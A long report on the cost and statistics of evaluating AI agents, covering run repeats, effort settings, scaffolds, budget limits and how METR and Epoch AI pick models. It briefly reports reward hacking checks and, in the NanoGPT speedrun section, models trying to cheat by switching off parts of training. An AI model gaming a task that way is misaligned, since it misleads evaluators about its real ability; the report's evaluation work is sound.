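The benchmarks that testers repeat most have short questions, which cost little to rerun. Epoch AI plots each score with a margin of one standard error on either side, which contains the true score only about two-thirds of the time. Its 3-point interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond is based on 16 runs. Averaging that many runs would remove most of the chance variation between them, so most of the interval probably reflects the limited number of questions.

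According to Bjarnason and colleagues, research papers, model releases and community leaderboards usually report agent benchmark results from a single run, and many papers don't state the number of runs. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, records one attempt per task, citing common practice, though it also gives error bars. One run can give a very misleading score on an individual task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. A single task is an extreme case, because averaging over many tasks evens out much of this variation.

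Cost is a plausible reason for the difference between the two groups. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of every task would have raised the cost of the Princeton leaderboard's original study from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs of PaperBench, the benchmark on reproducing research papers, would cost more than $75,000 for one agent. Both figures are the cost of a single run multiplied by eight, not amounts anyone has paid. Eight runs also help little for some purposes. In the METR example, they would cost eight times as much and reduce the standard error for the wider class from 5.0 to 4.2.

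The case for eight runs is stronger when the tester wants to know whether a model is dependable. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds at a task in all of *k* attempts. In its tests, GPT-4o solved less than half of the customer-service tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Hugging Face says the score falls from 60% on a single run to 25% when the benchmark requires eight successes in a row. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time, so a result of 25% means that the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others only some of the time. A tester can't see this difference from the average score or from one run per task.

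Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of bugs on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is more useful for judging what a model could do if a user kept trying, and the 15.5% figure for deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

According to one calculation, a tester needs about nine passes per agent over the 500 bugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A pass with GPT-5.5 cost $760 in the June figures from the OpenHands Index, so nine passes would cost about $6,800 per agent and 36 would cost about $27,400. The calculation leaves out between-task variance, so nine passes show only which agent is better on those 500 bugs. One pass per agent can be enough to detect a 10-point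 gap. The early leaders on a new benchmark are often that far apart, but rival flagship models are often closer.

### Effort settings

Many models can run at several effort settings, and testing them fully means running them at each one. Tests at different settings already make up a large part of the work on the Princeton leaderboard. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts 54 models in the leaderboard's data because it treats each effort setting as a separate model.

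The highest effort setting doesn't always give the best score, as the Vals.ai test of Claude Opus 5 showed. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort for four models across several benchmarks and scaffolds, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Each score came from a single run, often over 50 tasks or fewer, so chance could have reversed many of the smaller differences. Their "high" setting for Anthropic's models also allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result may not hold for newer models that can reason for much longer. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two agents that build statistical models. Token use rose with effort, but quality improved on only some measures, and each agent's more expensive attempts were not consistently better.

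Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI supported the runs with API credits. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run, 35% at least once in two runs, and 46% at least once across all 32. The gain from the first run to the second, 5.4 points, equals the within-task variance (0.054), which puts the standard error of a single run at about 1.4 points. In separate single runs, GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort and 27% at high, a difference about as large as chance would produce between two runs at the same setting.

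To limit costs, a tester might run one model at several effort settings and the rest at one. *MBABench-2.0* does this with Claude Fable 5.1, running it at low, high and maximum effort in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. This shows how effort affects that model, but readers can't use it to correct the other scores because the effect differs between models.

### Scaffolds, elicitation and token limits

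A second scaffold doubles the number of passes again, and it addresses an error that neither repeats nor new tasks can remove. A single scaffold can favour one company's models, as happened on Online Mind2Web. Hardy and colleagues put this into a formula for reliability, the share of the variation in models' scores that comes from real differences between the models:

*reliability = M / (M + T/N + S/a + R/(N × a))*

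*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance from different tasks being hard for different models, *S* is the variance from different scaffolds suiting different models, and *R* is the remaining variance. *N* is the number of tasks and *a* is the number of scaffolds. As *N* grows, the terms with *T* and *R* shrink toward zero, but *S/a* doesn't change.

Hardy and colleagues estimated these quantities for the nine benchmarks on the Princeton leaderboard. Every benchmark ranked complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) reliably, with values from 0.94 to 0.99. Reliability for ranking the models themselves ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would raise this reliability by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online Mind2Web. These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or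 three scaffolds. On the measure of whether different scaffolds rank models alike, Online Mind2Web scored 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

Using one general-purpose scaffold for every benchmark saves money but can lower scores. In the Princeton data, the general scaffold cost less than a specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

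Testers can avoid running every scaffold on every task by choosing one during elicitation. METR uses its practice tasks to choose among scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These tasks should be separate from the main ones, because if a tester tried several scaffolds on the main tasks and reported the best score, that score would be partly due to luck. Chance also affects the practice results. If the practice set had 20 tasks like those in the GPT-5 example, one run per task would give a standard error of 11 points, so a tester could easily pick the worse of two scaffolds that differ by 5 points. Testers can reduce this risk by reading the records of failed runs, which can help them see why one scaffold did worse.

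Of these settings, token limits cost the least to get wrong. A limit keeps testers from paying for an agent that is making no progress, but if it is too low it stops a model that would have succeeded. Epoch AI normally allowed 100,000 tokens per FrontierMath problem, and GPT-5 exceeded this on 3% of problems. With a limit ten times as high, it never ran out and scored 29% instead of 25%. Solving every problem on which it had been cut off would have added only about three points, so part of the increase was probably chance. Raising the limit tenfold doesn't raise the bill tenfold, because testers pay only for the tokens the model uses. The extra cost comes from the few runs that would otherwise have stopped, and on agent tasks those can be the most expensive.

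### More models or more precise scores

All of these choices multiply one another:

*total cost = models × effort settings × scaffolds × runs per task × cost of a pass*

If a pass through the 100-task example benchmark above costs $500 for every model, a $12,000 budget covers 24 passes. The table shows the options with one scaffold and one effort setting. The third column gives the smallest gap between two models that would be statistically significant at the 95% level, if the comparison concerns only these 100 tasks.

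| Models tested | Runs per task | Smallest detectable gap | Standard error for the wider class of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 8.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 12 | 2 | 5.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 6 | 3.3 points | 4.25 points |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |

Going from one run to six reduces the detectable gap by more than half, but the same budget then covers only four models instead of 24. Testing each model once at every combination of three effort settings and two scaffolds also limits the tester to four models. The choice is harsher at real prices, which vary by model. One flagship model at its highest setting can use up the budget for several cheaper ones, so a tester who insists on six runs has a reason to leave it out.

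For a tester who mainly wants to show which models exist and roughly how capable each one is, running many models once each is a reasonable use of money, as long as readers don't put much weight on gaps of a few points. Testers who want to know whether a new model has passed a threshold or overtaken its predecessor need more runs of fewer models. They can also repeat only some of the tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) worked out how to split a fixed budget when estimating a score on a fixed set of tasks. In their example, a tester with 880 coding tasks and money for 1,100 answers runs every task once and then repeats 220 of them, chosen at random before seeing any results.

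The repeats mainly show how much the tester can trust the first answers. If the model gives the same result both times on nearly all of the 220 tasks, it probably would on the other 660 too, and the tester can justify a narrow interval. With one run per task, the score might be exactly right, but the tester couldn't show it. Cheng and colleagues replayed recorded answers from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and compared this method with spreading the 1,100 answers at random over all the planned runs. This method gave narrower intervals on average in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. They measured cost by the number of answers, which suits short coding questions better than agent runs, where one repeat can cost many times as much as another.

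Spreading the same number of runs over more benchmarks can also improve a ranking. For ranking models on agent work in general, Hardy and colleagues project that a fixed number of tasks gives a reliability of about 0.44 if they all come from one benchmark, and 0.75 if they come from nine. The projection leaves out the cost of setting up the other eight benchmarks, and spreading runs doesn't help a tester who needs a precise score on one skill.

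## How METR chooses which models to measure

METR gives only a brief account of how it picks models. It tries to evaluate notable releases, but its capacity is limited and it does not promise to cover them all. It tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess autonomy-related risks, and it sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes a result once the model is public and it is confident in its estimate.

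METR researcher David Rein explained the concern behind that priority in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in late September 2025. METR worries most that AI systems will do so much of AI research that progress speeds up sharply. One company could then gain a great deal of power, and safety checks could fail before anyone noticed. This is one reason METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein said METR would be much more concerned once time horizons reached about 40 hours, a week of human work. METR also fits its trend line only to the best model available at each date, so a weaker model adds a point to the chart without changing the trend.

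### The steps of one evaluation

METR's evaluations start with getting access to the model, followed by elicitation on practice tasks, the full runs, and the review. Getting access can take more staff time for an open-weight model than for a closed model with a well-known API, even if the open-weight model's tokens cost much less, because METR first has to find a stable host that won't keep any of METR's private task data.

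In a full evaluation, the agent attempts each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs for the roughly 170 tasks in the original suite. If METR used all 228 tasks that Fithian counted, it would need 1,368 runs. Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a token or time limit.

During the review, METR looks for reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task by taking a shortcut instead of doing it as intended. Several people decide how to score suspicious runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR is trying to shorten it.

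The analysis can still leave METR without a usable number. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, meaning the value of *t* at which the model's probability of success is one half, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A good estimate of *h* requires some tasks that the model mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data are not enough to tell whether its horizon is slightly longer than those tasks or several times as long.

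The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. METR's interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to how it analyzed the data. It had just corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

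Under METR's publication rule, a model could go through the full set of runs and still not appear on the chart. It's unclear how often this has happened.

### Which models made the list

METR keeps a log of the models it adds to its time-horizon page. As of early September 2026, the entries ran from March 6, 2025 to May 8, 2026. The table counts the entries by developer.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 (to May 8) |
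|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 |
| Google | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 8 |

The single Qwen entry covers more than one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts in both years because METR added it in November 2025 and again in February 2026, just after moving to a larger task set called Time Horizon 1.1.

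Five of the 14 entries for 2025 are open-weight: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, the Qwen models, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All eight entries for 2026 are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. METR gives no reason for the change, and eight entries in four months are too few to show that it reflects a policy. METR added models faster in 2026, about one every 16 days from January to May 8, compared with about one every 21 days between March and December 2025.

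The log leaves out some models that METR measured. In 2025, tdko, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noted that METR had tested the June preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a time horizon of 39 minutes, compared with 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. The log has no entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4. METR tested a Google model that year, although the table shows zero for Google.

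METR names three recent models without a time horizon, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, but does not explain each case individually. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 had been available since the spring. By September the list was out of date, because Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The log contains none of these newer models, and METR had added nothing to it for almost four months.

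### What one more model costs METR

METR pays some costs once for all models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, timed people on three groups of tasks: RE-Bench, 66 new short tasks, and HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). Rein estimated that the human timing for HCAST alone cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He said creating the tasks, whether from scratch or by adapting existing work, was harder and more expensive than timing them.

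METR has already paid these costs by the time a model comes out, so they can't directly explain why it measured one model's time horizon but not that of another released the same month. If human timing cost $100,000, that would be about $3,800 for each of the 26 systems in Fithian's data, and the average would fall with each new model measured.

Each new model does need its own test runs, which use tokens. Rein said that METR's scaffold had been limiting each run to about 8 million tokens. In the earlier example, where each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, an agent would reach that limit after 87 steps, counting the tokens it rereads. At the example's prices, the run would cost $5.54 with prompt caching and $33.41 without it. A thousand such runs would cost about $5,500 with caching and $33,400 without it.

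Many of METR's tasks take a person only minutes, so most runs should end well before the limit. But the cost per token could be higher than in the example because METR's agents write a lot at each step. Rein described agents that take 10 to 50 actions on a long task and reason at length before each one. In some scaffolds, the model proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best.

Staff time costs a similar amount. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for skilled machine-learning work, one person working full-time for one to two weeks would cost $6,000 to $12,000. METR doesn't say how many people work on an evaluation or for how many hours. Because developers give METR many of its tokens free but it pays its own reviewers, staff time is more likely than token costs to limit how many models it covers.

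In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Rein whether agents might become more expensive than people as tasks got longer. Rein said that cost "isn't the biggest concern of ours", because a run at the token limit was still at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert to do one of the longer tasks. He expected that to change for very long tasks, and he wanted METR to measure success and cost together when it did. Since he was comparing the cost of agents with the cost of people, his answer shows little about METR's own budget.

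### Running out of long tasks

The supply of tasks can still affect which models get a time horizon, because METR needs tasks that a new model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and the rest were estimates.

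Rein said long tasks are harder to time because they require people with more specialized skills, who charge more and fail more often, and METR can't use the time from a failed attempt. Bonuses for success can help, but some people then give up early on a hard task to move on to one they expect to finish.

Timing people on the 26 long tasks that lack measured times could cost METR as much as all the human timing for HCAST, or more. If each task took 16 hours and three people attempted each one, the work would take 1,248 hours and cost about $150,000 at $120 an hour, the rate for a software engineer in METR's own cost comparisons. If each task took a full working week, the cost would be about $374,000. METR would also have to pay for further attempts to replace the failed ones.

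METR also had less time to do this than Rein expected. In September 2025, he extended the recent trend and predicted time horizons of 16 hours by the fall of 2026. In May 2026, METR added its warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, on the same day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Rein's interview and METR's later notes suggest that by the spring of 2026, the shortage of long tasks limited METR more than token prices did. They don't show that the shortage caused any particular gap in METR's measurements, and METR would not have needed the missing tasks to measure a mid-range model's time horizon.

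### Running models until they stop improving

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes asking METR for the cost of running its benchmark on each model so that he could plot it against release date. METR told him that the totals would be misleading. Its headline numbers are meant to show the best performance a model can reach at any cost, so METR keeps adding tokens until performance levels off. For some models it spends just enough to reach this plateau, and for others it spends many times more than needed.

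Ord turned instead to a chart on METR's page about GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task. Let *H(c)* be the time horizon a model reaches when each task costs *c* dollars. Ord defines the hourly cost as:

*hourly cost = c / H(c)*

The hours are human working hours, so a model that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour. The hourly cost is lowest where spending 1% more extends the time horizon by 1%, a point Ord calls the sweet spot. Past it, each extra dollar extends the time horizon by less. Ord places the start of the plateau where a 10% increase in spending extends the time horizon by only 1%, and he acknowledges that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

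| Model or person | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | sweet spot | $120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | tasks of 1.5 hours | $350 |

Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising along with time horizons, and that some models, at the limit of their ability, already cost about as much as people. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and some curves jump at the end because certain models give their answer only at the last moment.

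Ord also doubted the OpenAI figures. Judging by its page, METR had apparently estimated those prices from the price of o1, an older and more expensive model, and Ord thought the true costs could be several times lower. A second METR chart, which uses token counts instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

Rein's token limit is another reason to doubt these costs. GPT-5 would cost $240 for a two-hour task at $120 an hour, and o3 would cost $525 for a 1.5-hour task at $350 an hour. If both ran under a limit of 8 million tokens, GPT-5's tokens would have to cost at least $30 per million on average and o3's at least $66. Most tokens in an agent run are normally input, which cost $15 per million even on Claude Opus 4.1. Rein's view that agents were at least ten times cheaper than people fits better with the lower costs Ord suspected.

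Ord's account supports the view that METR doesn't choose models by their token costs, since a tester short of tokens would stop running a model once its performance levelled off. But a token limit may still have lowered the score of one model METR tested, GPT-5. The chart Ord used comes from METR's discussion of whether it had stopped GPT-5 too early, before its performance had levelled off.

### The expenditure horizon

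In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. The costs include tokens, computing for experiments and human labor.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware (described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*). Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the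 contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

Gains had become more expensive over the course of the contest. The Decoder reports a total speedup of 33-fold, equal to about 350 successive gains of 1%, and gives METR's estimate of all the human effort as $250,000. That averages about $700 per 1% gain, less than a third of the current figure.

According to The Decoder, METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from record 78 of March 2026, with a limit of $10,000 per run. Among them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no real progress when METR checked their results. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but most were small parameter changes. Models also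 tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

These horizons depend heavily on the human estimate. If an agent's gains level off at 1.5% and a person needs $2,500 for each 1%, the two must break even at or below $3,750. If a person needs $5,000 instead, that limit doubles to $7,500 even though the agent's performance hasn't changed. METR says the human figure is very uncertain.

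The new measure doesn't need hundreds of tasks with measured human times, because the contest's records supply the comparison. It also avoids the problem of a model passing every task, since contestants can always try to cut more time. But the runs are much more expensive. Six runs at the full $10,000 would cost $60,000, more than Kapoor and colleagues spent on their whole original study. Part of that money pays for graphics processors rather than tokens. If a later model's horizon came close to $10,000, METR would have to raise the limit to measure it.

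METR spent this money on GPT-5.5, one of the three models it listed as having no time horizon, so it had access to the model by July and was willing to budget up to $10,000 per run. Lack of access or token prices are therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5 still had no time horizon in September. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.8.

METR tested only agents working alone. The Decoder notes that researchers more often use AI as a tool. METR thinks a person who used an agent well could in theory get more for the same money than either could alone, but it is cautious because people working with AI sometimes did worse in its earlier studies than people without it. Testing this properly would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI, which METR says would be hard to organize.

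### Company assessments and the November update

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whether AI companies could lose control of their systems. Each assessment covers a whole company rather than a single model, using tests of the most advanced models and information that METR requests from the companies. The report also describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it. METR added that model to its time-horizon page on November 19, 2025, so this evaluation closely fits METR's stated priority.

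A year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the investigation took 11 weeks, at least five times as long as the minimum for measuring a time horizon. It covered unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence for them. It is unclear whether the investigation delayed any time horizon measurements.

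METR returned to public models on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update. Models had to design new evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton leaderboard, welcomed the more creative tests but said the field needed much more work to understand what models can do.

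## How Epoch AI, academic groups and leaderboards choose

Epoch AI covers many more models than METR, which spends weeks on each one and publishes few results. Epoch's capabilities index, which puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale, has entries for 264 models. Epoch can cover this many partly because other organisations run most of the tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the index. Epoch runs 13 of them itself, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately, and takes scores for the other 46 from outside sources.

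### Epoch's rule for models and benchmarks

Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main AI companies, because it mainly wants to track the best performance available. It is also interested in the best open-weight models, models from outside the US, and models whose training compute it can estimate, so that it can study how performance varies with openness, country and training compute. Under these criteria, it has little reason to test a cheaper closed model from an American company if it cannot estimate the model's training compute.

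Epoch's stated rule for choosing benchmarks includes price, but its rule for choosing models doesn't. Epoch began with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 partly because they were convenient to run. It looks for outside results mainly on benchmarks that reflect economically valuable work, are widely used, and "would be prohibitively expensive" for Epoch to run itself. Which models get a score on those benchmarks depends on someone else's budget and interests. If a leaderboard's maintainers skip an expensive flagship, Epoch's index lacks that score too. Epoch also has less insight into how the maintainers ran the models they did include.

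Epoch applies a narrower rule to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It typically tests flagship releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and other systems at its discretion (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). Each model gets four runs per problem, of up to a million output tokens each.

The number of repeats can also vary widely between models. In the study for which OpenAI provided API credits, Epoch AI compared 32 runs of GPT-5 and 20 of o4-mini with a single run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved, while the single Deep Think run solved two. A tester who wants to know which problems AI can solve at all may learn more from one run of another model than from many repeats of the same one.

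### Testing old models again

When Epoch corrects or upgrades a benchmark, the old scores cannot be compared with the new ones. It must then pay to rerun every earlier model or choose which ones to rerun.

In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token budget on FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly running out. It then re-ran "a selection of recent, high-performing models", according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The private part of the benchmark had 338 problems at the time, so the new limit of one million tokens per problem allowed up to 338 million tokens per run. At $25 per million tokens, the highest possible bill for running one model once rose from $845 to $8,450, although most problems would use far less than the limit.

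Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch upgraded its version of the benchmark in February 2026 and re-evaluated "key models", whose scores rose significantly. The default chart now shows only results from the upgraded version, so it omits models that Epoch didn't rerun. At the OpenHands Index's June prices of $715 to $935 for one pass with a flagship model, rerunning 20 flagship models would cost $14,300 to $18,700.

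The same thing happened with the second version of FrontierMath, released after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's copy of Epoch's posts, shows that Epoch first added scores for "a selection of notable models", including recent Claude Opus models. Epoch promised scores for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT Pro models "shortly". It soon added Fable 5, which led the new leaderboard in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), dated June 12.

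Epoch gave no reason for any of these selections. Cost is a plausible reason, especially for the Pro models, which use a lot of computing, but Epoch's earlier trouble with those models was technical. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because the API kept timing out. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff had also used web apps to test GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, which had no API at the time.

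When Epoch AI does explain an incomplete test, it usually cites an unreliable API. It ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through a hosting company, Fireworks, to keep the problems secure, but so many requests failed that it used only a random 100 of the 290 problems. The smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI retried failed problems at least ten times, then marked ten of the 290 as wrong. If the model had solved those ten at its usual rate, its score of 38% would have been about one percentage point higher.

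API errors had a much larger possible effect on the score of xAI's Grok 4. They affected 8 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set. Epoch sent those problems straight to scoring, where they generally counted as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. Epoch chose this method because the evaluation was urgent, so the constraint was time rather than money.

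When Epoch corrected a single Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it limited the cost by re-running only that problem, and only on models that had scored above 10%. Weaker models were unlikely to solve it, so skipping them probably had little effect on accuracy. Epoch can't use this method when it changes the scaffold or the token budget, because either change can affect every problem.

### A limit of $300 per problem

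Epoch's most explicit spending rule applies to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark it released in September 2026. The benchmark contains 68 unsolved conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems on a website he runs. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A full run should therefore cost at most $20,400.

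The budget is partly a response to how companies announce mathematical results. They often omit how many problems a model attempted and how much the attempts cost, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Epoch makes its list of problems and spending limit public and applies the same limit to every model.

Epoch ran five models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, costing $218 and $247. The others solved none, and according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all their attempts ran out of budget. If every attempt reached the spending limit, testing those four models cost about $81,600.

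The table compares this limit with those on three other Epoch benchmarks. The last column gives the highest possible bill for one model at Claude Opus 5's prices, assuming every new token is an output token, the most expensive kind.

| Benchmark | Limit on each attempt | Highest possible bill |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, first version (338 private problems) | 1 million tokens, input and output combined | $8,450 |
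| FrontierMath: Open Problems (about 50 problems, four attempts each) | 1 million output tokens | $5,000, plus input |
| SWE-bench Verified (484 of its 500 bugs) | 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones | $29,040 |
| FrontierMath Erdős (68 conjectures) | $300 or 72 hours | $20,400 |

A benchmark can cost less to run than its limits allow. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI has seen models reach the limits only in unusual cases, such as an agent stuck in a loop. On the Erdős problems, nearly every attempt fails and so reaches the limit, which brings the actual cost close to the maximum. Hard benchmarks are therefore expensive even when models score close to zero.

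### What a fixed budget measures

A token limit lets every model read and write the same amount, but the tester pays more for models with higher prices. With a dollar limit, the tester pays about the same for every model that uses up its budget, and more expensive models get fewer tokens. The dollar limit removes one reason to leave out a flagship model, but it also makes the score depend on the developer's prices.

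Epoch accidentally tried both methods on Astra. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices when the tests began, so Epoch counted its tokens at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts that had stopped at a nominal $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. With roughly the same token allowance as Sol, Astra solved three conjectures. One solution cost $405 at Astra's real prices, over the $300 limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. If OpenAI cut Astra's prices by 26%, that solution would count, even though the model's mathematical ability would be unchanged.

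The correction isn't perfect, because Astra could check its remaining budget while it worked. When it had really spent $300, the tool showed about $140 left, so it might have paced itself differently with the right figure. The mistake also made the run more expensive. At list prices, Astra's 68 attempts cost about $36,000 to $38,000, not the roughly $20,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom give.

They also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures using more than $220,000 of compute. That averages about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 under the $300 limit. Part of the money went on solving the same problems again, and 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced nothing.

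These records allow an estimate of how the score depends on the limit. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each, and problem 126 in all four attempts, for $154 to $249 each. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, for $363 and $617 respectively. The table counts the solutions that fall within each limit.

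| Limit per attempt | Average number of conjectures solved | Highest cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | $6,800 |
| $200 | 1.2 | $13,600 |
| $300 | 2.0 | $20,400 |
| $700 | 2.9 | $47,600 |
| $1,400 | 3.2 | $95,200 |

With a limit of $100, Astra would have scored zero about two times in three, like the other four models. Above $300, each extra solution costs much more, and the estimates are rougher because some failed attempts might have succeeded with more money. A model may also work differently when told its budget is $100 rather than $1,000.

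Giving a model one attempt per problem can also miss problems it solves only some of the time. A model with a one-in-three chance on each of two conjectures, and no chance on the rest, would score zero 44% of the time. Astra solved two problems and each rival solved none, but on the scores alone that difference could easily be chance. Repeated attempts show that Astra solves those two problems reliably. Epoch reports no repeats for the other models, so their scores of zero are less certain.

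The $300 also has to cover writing the proof in Lean, which can take more work than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. At ten tokens per line and $25 per million output tokens, writing that code once would use the whole budget, so a model could find a correct argument and still get no credit.

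A fixed budget also doesn't show what a developer can do with its own models without that limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Future models may have been trained on these solutions, so Epoch plans to compare models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. If all 17 drop out, 51 will remain, and the maximum cost of a full run will fall to $15,300.

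### Research groups

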